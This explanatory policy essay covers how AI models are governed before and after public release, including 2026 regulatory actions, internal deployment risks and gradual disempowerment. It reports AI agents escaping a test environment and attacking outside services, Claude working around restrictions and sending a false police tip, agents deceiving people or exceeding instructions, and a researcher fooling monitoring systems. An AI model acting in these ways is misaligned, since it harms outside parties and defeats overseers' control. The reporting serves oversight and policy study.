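Models can also harm outsiders by accident while their makers are testing or using them. According to IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a restricted test environment in July 2026. They took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

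In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

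In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident. Customers had been able to use Haiku 4.5 since 2025, so the case is weak evidence that unreleased models are especially dangerous. But blocking sales of the model would not have prevented the tip, because no customer was involved.

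### Why companies might keep their best models

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that companies will use the most advanced systems internally first and may never release some of them. They expect the most valuable use of such a system to be automating the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive. If a company could go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, the added research capacity might soon be worth far more than its income from selling access.

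Competition could also lead companies to keep their models secret. A rival can learn from a released model or use it to speed up its own research. If the first company to build AGI gained an advantage that nobody could overcome, each company would have a reason to keep its strongest model to itself until it had secured that advantage.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished its speech model Voice Engine more than a year before making it public. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release. Safe Superintelligence plans to keep its systems in-house until it has built superintelligence. But long delays can have other causes. OpenAI delayed Voice Engine partly to do safety research.

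The first part of their prediction has held up well, since OpenAI's topology model was doing important work before outsiders could use it. The evidence that companies are losing interest in sales is weaker. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026. It still sells its most capable models, though it reserves Claude Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, for approved organisations.

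Competition also gives companies a strong reason to release new models. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A company that withheld its new models would have to sell older ones, and the best open-weight models match the leaders' general abilities after about three months. Keeping a model secret is therefore expensive unless the company gains more from using it than from selling it.

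That balance could change if AI did most of the research. The gap between a company's best internal model and what the public can use would then tend to widen. IFP warns that such a gap could give a company great economic power, or a large advantage in cyber operations and persuasion, though it calls these risks speculative.

Stix and colleagues add that an internal model may have fewer safeguards than the version customers get. Developers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which carry out every request, including harmful ones. An internal model might also have permission to change the company's code, run large experiments or help train its successor. Companies are also under less commercial pressure to make a model reliable when only their own staff use it, because their reputation is less at stake.

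### Access to four companies' internal models

METR tested part of this argument between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information on how the companies used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether these models had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission.

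METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected later models to be much better at this.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents were already doing significant engineering work inside AI companies. They could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to complete the task or appear to do so. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

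A METR researcher also spent several weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring systems with modest effort. A real model would have found this harder because it would have had to plan the attack in written reasoning that the company could read. METR judged that monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

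The exercise had weaknesses as a form of oversight. Each company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. METR let companies remove details, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and did not consider very relevant. Its access depended entirely on the companies' cooperation, whereas anyone can test a publicly released model.

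### Who depends on the public, and for how long

Developers of advanced AI depend strongly on the public only for money, and this applies mainly to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that have no other large business. Without customers, Anthropic could continue its research for perhaps one to three years, but it would have to give up most of its planned expansion much sooner. Google and Meta could last longer, and a major government could continue for as long as it was willing to pay.

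A ban on public releases would therefore slow the development of advanced AI rather than stop it, much as a cut to a research budget would. The ban would be weaker still if it allowed sales to selected firms, which could provide income and feedback on tasks that no program can check. It would also do little to prevent a dangerous discovery, an accident during testing or an acceleration of AI research, since all of these can happen without outside users.

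AI companies still need sales to pay for more chips, and Anthropic has made spending commitments on the assumption that its sales will keep growing. This dependence may not last. If AI takes over most of the research, a company with enough chips and enough money to run for a year might gain more by keeping its models to itself than by selling access to them. A ban on releases would then affect the leading developer less than any other.

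## Controlling AI at the point of release

A government can require developers to submit finished AI models for testing and allow public release only if the results are acceptable. Most countries handle new medicines this way. But a medicine has no effect until somebody takes it, while a company can use an AI model internally as soon as training ends.

Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Claude Mythos on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Project post from that summer. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* that the company had the model for at least six weeks before announcing it. A check at release comes after all of that internal use. If the company publishes the weights, the check is also the last chance to act, because nobody can recall the copies.

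### What triggers the duties in Europe, California and China

The EU's AI Act ties its duties for general-purpose models to "placing on the market", which Article 3 defines as making a model available in the EU for the first time. The model must be supplied as part of a commercial activity, but access can be free, and a release to a few European companies can be enough.

These duties mostly do not cover purely internal use. Recital 97, which guides interpretation of the Act but is not itself binding, exempts a company's use of its own model for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose unreleased model writes much of the code for its products might not qualify.

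Once a model is on the market, the Commission can order its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act is much vaguer about when a model is safe enough. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* objects that neither the Act nor its guidance specifies how much providers must reduce cybersecurity risks or how to measure the reduction.

California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. This includes limited releases, except those mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. Large developers' reports must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. The state does not approve the report, so a company can publish alarming results and release the model the same day.

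SB 53 also covers some internal use. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They also send the state regular summaries of these risks, but the summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use such AI without offering it to the public. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

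That assessment is mainly about content. Under a 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, a model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. China therefore comes closest of the three to having a true checkpoint before release, but a model could pass the assessment and still be dangerously good at attacking computers.

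| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | First commercial supply in the EU, paid or free | Making a model available to a third party | Offering a service to the public in mainland China |
| Internal use | Mostly exempt, with disputed limits | Safety framework and regular risk summaries | Exempt |
| Power over a release | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | Authorities can suspend a service |

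### Whether the EU's research exemption covers escaped models

Two accidents in the summer of 2026 raised the question of how far the AI Act applies to a company's own testing. OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during tests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

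Citing unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers who doubt that the Act applies can point to Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Although the attack was on a real company, an agent that escapes from a laboratory by accident does not fit this definition well.

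The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the accidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. But Article 55 binds only a "provider", and the Act defines a provider partly by whether it places a model on the market. If OpenAI never sold the model that escaped, it may not count as its provider.

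No court has ruled on this, but on the text alone, the companies seem to have the better case if nobody outside the company has used the model, and the Commission seems to have the better case if the model was already on sale when the company tested it. A model that escaped first and went on sale later falls between these two cases. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main pre-training run, which suggests that the Commission would also apply the duties to the period before the model went on sale.

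### How the American government held up releases in 2026

No US law lets the federal government block a model because it is unsafe. In the summer of 2026 the government nevertheless got one company to withdraw a model and another to postpone a public release.

Anthropic voluntarily imposed the first restriction of the year. In April it announced Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, but did not release it to the public. It gave selected operators of critical infrastructure access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. Just Security stresses that no regulator could have required Anthropic to withhold the model or prevented its release. A group of unauthorised users still reportedly gained access within weeks.

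In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

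Ten days later the government acted without the framework. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. On 12 June the government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

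The timeline in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that Fable was recalled three days after its launch, although some accounts, including *Beware delaying public deployment*, describe this as a delay to its deployment.

The recall was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if Anthropic is right, the recall removed an ability that anyone could still get from other models.

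The government published neither its order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to stop shipments of chip equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but before this order it had never used one to bar every foreigner in the world from a product.

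*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports reactions to the order. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, could not understand why it wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping American models from the British. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set by law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

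Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable back the next day. The interruption lasted almost 19 days, longer than the two weeks given in the title of Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

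Access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was restricted before its public launch. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company began a preview for a small group of partners, which numbered 20 according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, but a staff memo by Sam Altman, quoted in Park's *The Federal Gate*, describes officials as "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after the administration had approved a broad release, as Quartz (2026) reported.

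Park attributes the restriction to the executive order, but the order's framework did not exist yet and would be voluntary. OpenAI complied with a request that was presumably hard to refuse, since the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's model offline two weeks earlier.

On 4 August the White House reviewed a draft of the framework with the leading companies. It had no plans to publish the text, according to Forlini (2026), and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the final version was still unpublished on 10 September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted it made public. Outsiders know about the framework mostly from press reports that rely on unnamed sources.

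*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports suggesting that the framework covers state-of-the-art closed models that pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk". Open-weight models appear to be exempt. A company can submit a covered model for up to 30 days before release, as close to launch-ready as possible. During the review, the model would reportedly stay in a secure environment, with limited access for the company's own employees.

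That last condition is unusual because it would slow internal use as well as release. But it would take effect late, since a model that is nearly ready for launch has probably been in use inside the company for weeks. A company that does not plan to release its model also has no reason to submit it.

On 9 November Anthropic again released one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. A developer can therefore make a model public for most purposes while restricting a few abilities to approved customers.

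### What providers can see, and where their view ends

Restricting abilities in this way depends on monitoring customers. When someone uses a model through a company's website or programming interface, every request goes to computers the company controls. The company can check the request and the answer, compare them with the account's earlier activity, and block an answer before the customer sees it.

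OpenAI uses several of these powers for GPT-5.6. Classifiers check for cyber and biological misuse while the model is writing. If one detects a possible violation in a higher-risk case, the model may pause while a larger model reads the conversation, and the user never sees an answer that the larger model judges forbidden. A detection can also lead to a review of the account's other conversations. This longer history helps show whether a question about a software flaw came from an attacker or from the engineer who has to fix it.

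When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, Anthropic sends it to a less capable model and notifies the user. Anthropic also requires customers' data to be stored for 30 days so that it can investigate attacks that get through. It tuned its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and users complained.

Some false alarms are unavoidable because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of harmful requests but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 100,000. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine, so a second, more careful check is worthwhile.

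Providers can use what they learn from monitoring to close accounts, repair safeguards and warn others. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) and to share its threat reports before publishing them. Monitoring can also expose competitors who copy a model by collecting its answers, as Anthropic accused MiniMax of doing.

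These controls stop working once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model. The model runs on the user's hardware, so the developer cannot read the requests or cut off access. The user can leave out any classifier that came with the model and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours of the government's order, but Moonshot AI could not have done the same to copies of Kimi K2.7 on other people's computers. Whoever controls the release of an open-weight model can therefore decide only once, before anyone has seen how the public will use it.

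### Why a delay can widen the gap

People who favor a checkpoint at release usually assume that the danger begins when the public gets the model. Just Security, for instance, recommends letting regulators pause a release, and counts it as an advantage that regulators would not interfere in training, testing or refinement. *Beware delaying public deployment* takes almost the opposite view, recommending against delaying a public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

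The post is mainly about the danger that an AI takes over, either for goals that no human has or on behalf of a few people. Its argument rests on five premises:

1. A company uses a new model internally before releasing it, and lets it do more and more AI research.
2. The model that does the research can shape the goals of its successor.
3. Once a successor is able to take over, people are unlikely to keep it unreleased for long.
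4. Public release helps society to understand AI, spreads its power among more people and gives outside safety researchers better tools.
5. A delay that applies only to public release leaves the internal research running.

If all five are true, the delay loses the benefits of release and leaves the main danger in place. Meanwhile, the gap between internal and public models grows, so the public and most of the government judge AI by models well behind those used internally.

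There is good evidence that AI companies use models internally before releasing them, as the history of Mythos shows, and METR tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. It is much less certain how far a model could pass on its goals to a successor. A model that fully automated research would have many opportunities to do so, because it would choose its successor's training data and write its tests, but today's models work under people who make most of the strategic decisions.

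The post gives four reasons to doubt that people could keep a dangerous model from being released. The model might pretend to be safe, outmanoeuvre the officials deciding whether to release it, or escape. Its usefulness would also pressure companies and countries to release it before their competitors released theirs. These reasons are plausible for an AI far more capable than people, but most of these problems would defeat internal controls too. They support acting earlier, while models are still weak enough to control. A release checkpoint could also do that if it applied to today's models and slowed work inside the company.

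Releasing a model has benefits, but they are hard to measure. A limited release to researchers, officials and selected businesses could provide some of them, but the AI Futures Project guesses that it would miss most, because people learn what a model can do through wide use. OpenAI made a similar complaint about the GPT-5.6 preview, saying that it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders, though OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want a full release.

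The size of the gap depends on the pace of research as well as on the delay. If a company holds back each model for d months while its research runs at a times the old pace, then at each release

internal-public gap = a × d months of progress at the old pace

About three and a half months passed between the first internal use of Mythos and the launch of Fable 5. METR's central estimate is that research at Anthropic moves at twice the old pace, which would make that gap equal to about seven months of progress at the old pace. METR's full range, from 1.1 to 2.9 times, gives four to ten months. If internal work continued during a 30-day review, the review would put the public about two more months behind at the central estimate, and further behind if research speeds up again.

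By this measure the government's interventions in June and July were minor. Fable was offline for less than three weeks, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview began. The directive against Fable may also have slowed internal use, since it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, but according to the post it probably did not delay development.

The post also lists the AI Act, SB 53 and liability for harm among the policies that might widen the gap. SB 53 seems a poor example because its transparency report can appear on the day of the release, and the law also has duties for internal use, which the post does not mention. The post's doubt about liability rests on the assumption that internal use does no direct harm. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July, is a counterexample. A company that had to pay for such accidents would have a reason to test more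 carefully even if it never released the model.

### Misuse and help for rivals

The most immediate reason to delay a release is to prevent misuse. If a model can find flaws in most of the world's software, giving only defenders access for a few months could prevent a great deal of damage. *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that delaying the first models that pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably makes people safer in the short term. But it rates that risk as quite low for models at the level of Mythos, and says a release soon after training would have been better.

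The post's conclusions are less certain over one to five years. Gradual releases let people discover how criminals use each model and let more defenders prepare. If a company held back several generations and then released a much stronger model, society would have to adapt to all the changes at once. A company could avoid that by always keeping the public well behind the frontier, but this would take discipline and cost a lot of revenue.

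The value of delaying a release probably depends on the type of misuse. A software company can repair a flaw and send the repair to millions of computers within days, so defenders benefit from a short head start and soon no longer need it. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, so a short delay gives little protection against an engineered virus. However, few people need detailed help with dangerous viruses for honest work, so a company can train a public model to refuse such help without hindering defenders much. In both cases, restricting a few abilities does less harm to the public than withholding the whole model, provided the safeguards hold. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a way to bypass them broadly.

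The more serious objection may be that release helps rivals, who can use the model in their own research or train on its answers. The post describes this as plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, because it would bring dangerous AI closer and reduce the leader's lead. A leader with a smaller lead has less time to stop and fix a problem. The post's guess is that the benefits of release are still greater, and it notes that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research.

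Such a block would help preserve the lead, but it would also preserve the part of the gap that matters most to the post's argument. The public could use the model for everything except developing its successor, while the company would keep using it for that work.

The AI Futures Project suggests a more radical policy for models that are nearly able to automate AI research. It thinks the best policy would be for companies to release each model publicly before using it for their own research. This would reverse the current order and remove the developer's head start. But it would also give rivals the model at once, and no company is likely to do it alone. The group also accepts that delaying releases might lead to later limits on development, and asks only that people who support delays for this reason be honest about it.

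### Reporting what happens inside

If the risks begin inside the company, governments need a way to learn about them before release. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, one company had completed its outside safety tests before broad internal use, one had completed only some, and one had waited until afterwards. One had no formal risk management for internal use. Only one reported logging everything its staff asked its models and keeping the records for at least 30 days. Anthropic now does this with the data of Fable's customers.

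Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single standard risk report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice. A company would write one whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing why that use was safe. They also want companies to report on insider threats, meaning employees who might misuse a model, but mainly in confidence to regulators, because a public description of weak points would help anyone who wanted to exploit them.

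Tying the report to the start of internal use is better than setting a fixed schedule. Under California's usual three-month cycle, a model that entered use the day after one summary might go unreported until the next. Mythos was announced six weeks after its first internal use, less than half that interval. However, each company would decide for itself whether a model was substantially more capable. A regulator could reduce this discretion by also requiring a report when a model received new powers, such as permission to run large experiments without approval.

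A useful report would describe what the model can do, how much research it does, what it can change without a person's approval and who can shut it down. Most of this would take little effort to write, because a careful company has to know it anyway. Deciding whether to believe the report is harder. METR could check Anthropic's claims only because the company gave it access, and most of the best evidence never became public.

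The three sets of rules do not solve this. The EU's Code is voluntary, although companies that refuse to sign it must show another way that they comply with the AI Act. California collects summaries but gives its emergency office no routine right to inspect the models behind them. The European Commission has a much stronger power to demand access to a model and evaluate it. But if the research exemption is as broad as some lawyers believe, the Commission may have to wait until the model is on the market.

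## Whether wide public use makes AI easier or harder to restrain

Once a model is on the market, millions of people may use it at work and at home. Some writers expect this to keep AI under control, because many people will notice its faults and can complain, sue or stop paying. Others expect wide use to make AI harder to restrain, because a society that relies more on AI loses more by switching it off, and its institutions may depend less on the people who object.

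### Shared values and shared law

Ray Kurzweil expected AI to become part of people. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that "it will reflect our values because it will be us", and that an open free market would instil human values in AI better than secretive government programmes would. In his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard asked "But which of us?" and said he expected the wealthy and powerful to get the technology first. He added that the same argument would justify leaving nuclear weapons unregulated, since people build and control those too. Today's models run in companies' data centres rather than in people's brains, so Kurzweil's reason for optimism hardly applies to them yet.

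In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that people should choose future robots more for their respect for law than for their values. He compares this to choosing a country to move to. People would want a place that paid for their skills, sold cheap goods and protected them from theft and violence, and they would care much less about how its residents answered surveys on values. While robots are about as capable as people, he thinks the best ones are productive and obey the law. Once robots are vastly more capable, people would live like retirees, who have little to sell but whose property is protected by law.

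This protection works best if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that humans use. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, on the same blog, Hanson therefore recommends letting emulated human minds live among ordinary people and lend and trade through the same institutions. He notes that everyone else could already agree to rob or kill retirees. Presumably they don't partly because a law that fails one group becomes less reliable for all the others.

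*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a response on the forum LessWrong, first considers when a powerful AI would gain by taking someone's property:

value of the property to the AI − cost of taking it > value of what the owner would produce with it

Suppose a piece of land is worth $1 million to an AI, while its owner would use it to produce something worth $200,000 to the AI. The AI gains by taking the land unless doing so costs it more than $800,000. As the AI improves, it can probably put the land to better use, so the cost of theft has to rise as well to deter it. Shared law could raise that cost if other AIs relied on the law and punished the thief.

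Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that law and trade would be enough. They point out that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 but fewer than two million by 1924, after engines had replaced many of them. Every horse could have stayed in work at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. An AI could also ruin people legally, for example by selling them addictive substances or talking them into bad trades.

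Sotala and Yampolskiy's main objection is that people could not police AIs far more capable than themselves. Other AIs would have to do it, and those AIs would already need acceptable values. An AI with the wrong goals might also behave well until it was strong enough to misbehave. Gradual change would give people more time, but they would still need trustworthy enforcers. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that integration can't replace the work of making AI safe. This is a convincing reply to Hanson's retirement scenario. It is a weaker objection to using the law to control today's models, because people still run the courts and the police.

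### How institutions might keep control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for relying on existing institutions. They call AI "normal" in the way electricity is, meaning that it may transform society but people can keep control of it without drastic new policies.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because companies must turn models into products and customers must reorganise their work around them. Electricity brought little measurable gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. More than two years ago, in August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working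 hours, according to a study they cite.

Slow adoption gives users time to find faults that the developer missed. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests its predictions partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

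Customers, courts and regulators can also punish careless companies. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poor safety contributed to these failures. A few companies are a small sample, but the explanation is plausible because a crash is easy to see and usually easy to trace to the car.

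They accept that correction has worked badly for social media. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, which makes it hard to hold any company responsible. Regulators were slow to act, and competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more heavily on the algorithms. With AI, some harms are easier to prove than others. A patient may be able to prove that a chatbot recommended the wrong dose, but nobody can easily prove that chatbots have slowly changed a country's opinions.

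In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that most observers did not foresee the popularity of AI companions or some of the harm from chatbots that flatter their users. They want governments to prepare for surprises by building resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* gives the example of software that finds security flaws far faster than any person. Anyone could download it, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used it to repair them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience requires many public bodies to work together and that the American government's record on this has been underwhelming. This is a serious weakness in their argument, which relies on institutions to correct faults.

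*AI is not normal technology*, another LessWrong post, objects that AI could arrive gradually and still be unlike earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself. That claim is harder to defend now that METR has estimated, in 2026, that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, mostly with help from AI. They could reply that fast research does not mean fast adoption, because they think AI's risks and benefits come from its deployment. But OpenAI's escaped agents attacked another company during testing, so slow adoption does not prevent every kind of harm.

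### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people largely because they depend on people. Voting and consumer choice matter, but companies also need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI could do most of this work, institutions could ignore people's wishes with much less harm to themselves, even if no AI planned a takeover.

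In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI replaced most workers, people would have less to spend unless governments redistributed income, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want. Strikes would also be a weak threat to employers who could carry on without the strikers.

Kulveit and colleagues compare governments in such a world to rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Rentier states depend less on taxing their citizens and can use this income to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxing people's work and spending. If protesters stop a quarter of that activity, the government loses 20 per cent of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies supplied 90 per cent of revenue and taxes on people's work and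 spending supplied the rest, the same protest would cost the government only 2.5 per cent. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, whereas automated forces might not.

Several other pressures would make wide use of AI hard to reverse. Companies that handed decisions to AI might outcompete those that kept people in charge. Workers would have less reason to learn skills they expected AI to take over, so fewer people could do the work if the AI were switched off. If most communication and entertainment went through AI, anyone who avoided it would be cut off from much of social life. People might also become attached to AIs that offered more patience and affection than other people did.

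AI companies already have reasons to lobby against regulation. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes. An AI company could do the same, and might also influence opinion through the news and advice its models give people. Relying on the state for protection also has a drawback, because citizens who live on redistributed AI profits depend on the government that provides them.

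Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out opposition, since all its feedback loops strengthen the decline. He argues that people respond to what they believe is happening, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise start a movement against it long before people had lost their influence. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a precedent in the public backlash that severely held back nuclear power in many countries.

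Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the problem and act together. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, making resistance harder. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but it does not show that the opposition would win. He also expects attachment to shape events, along with lock-in, in which past choices make it hard to change course.

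How much a backlash could achieve would probably depend on when it happened. So far, people have kept most of their economic leverage. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observes that American unemployment is below 5 per cent and that employment and wages are rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. These measures could show whether people's leverage is shrinking.

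### Refusing a product and giving up the technology

Customers who can easily leave one AI company may still be unable to do without AI. For either choice,

cost of leaving = value of the product − value of the best substitute + cost of switching

Suppose an AI assistant is worth $100,000 a year to a company, a rival assistant would be worth $95,000, and switching costs $10,000. Moving to the rival would cost the company $15,000 in the first year. Giving up AI altogether, with nothing to replace the assistant, would cost $110,000 even if the switching cost stayed at $10,000. Competition between developers makes it less costly to change assistants because it improves the alternatives. Giving up AI becomes more costly if the company lays off the people who could do the work without it. Wide use can therefore give customers more power over each developer while making society less able to refuse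 the technology.

**The GPT-4o protests** tested customers' power over one developer. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model known for its people-pleasing style, from ChatGPT. It restored the model for paying subscribers after strong protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model again on 13 February.

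Users then planned street protests at OpenAI's headquarters (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Some threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to OpenAI's investors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model*, 2026). A petition reportedly passed 20,000 signatures (National Herald, *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, 2026). OpenAI retired GPT-4o anyway. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, though this probably understates its popularity among the paying subscribers who had access to it.

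Free Press Journal also describes a study by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University, who analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week of the first withdrawal. More than 33 per cent described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22 per cent as a companion. These figures suggest that attachment to the chatbot helped turn a routine product change into an organised campaign. They do not show how common such attachment is, because people who post about losing a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users.

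The protesters won about six months of extra access and some influence over later models. OpenAI says their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. But the protesters used their power to demand a more agreeable style, even though OpenAI had withdrawn an update in April 2025 for making its model too flattering. Customers who can leave will not necessarily push a company towards safety. A government that withdrew a popular model because it was dangerous might face the same anger from far more people.

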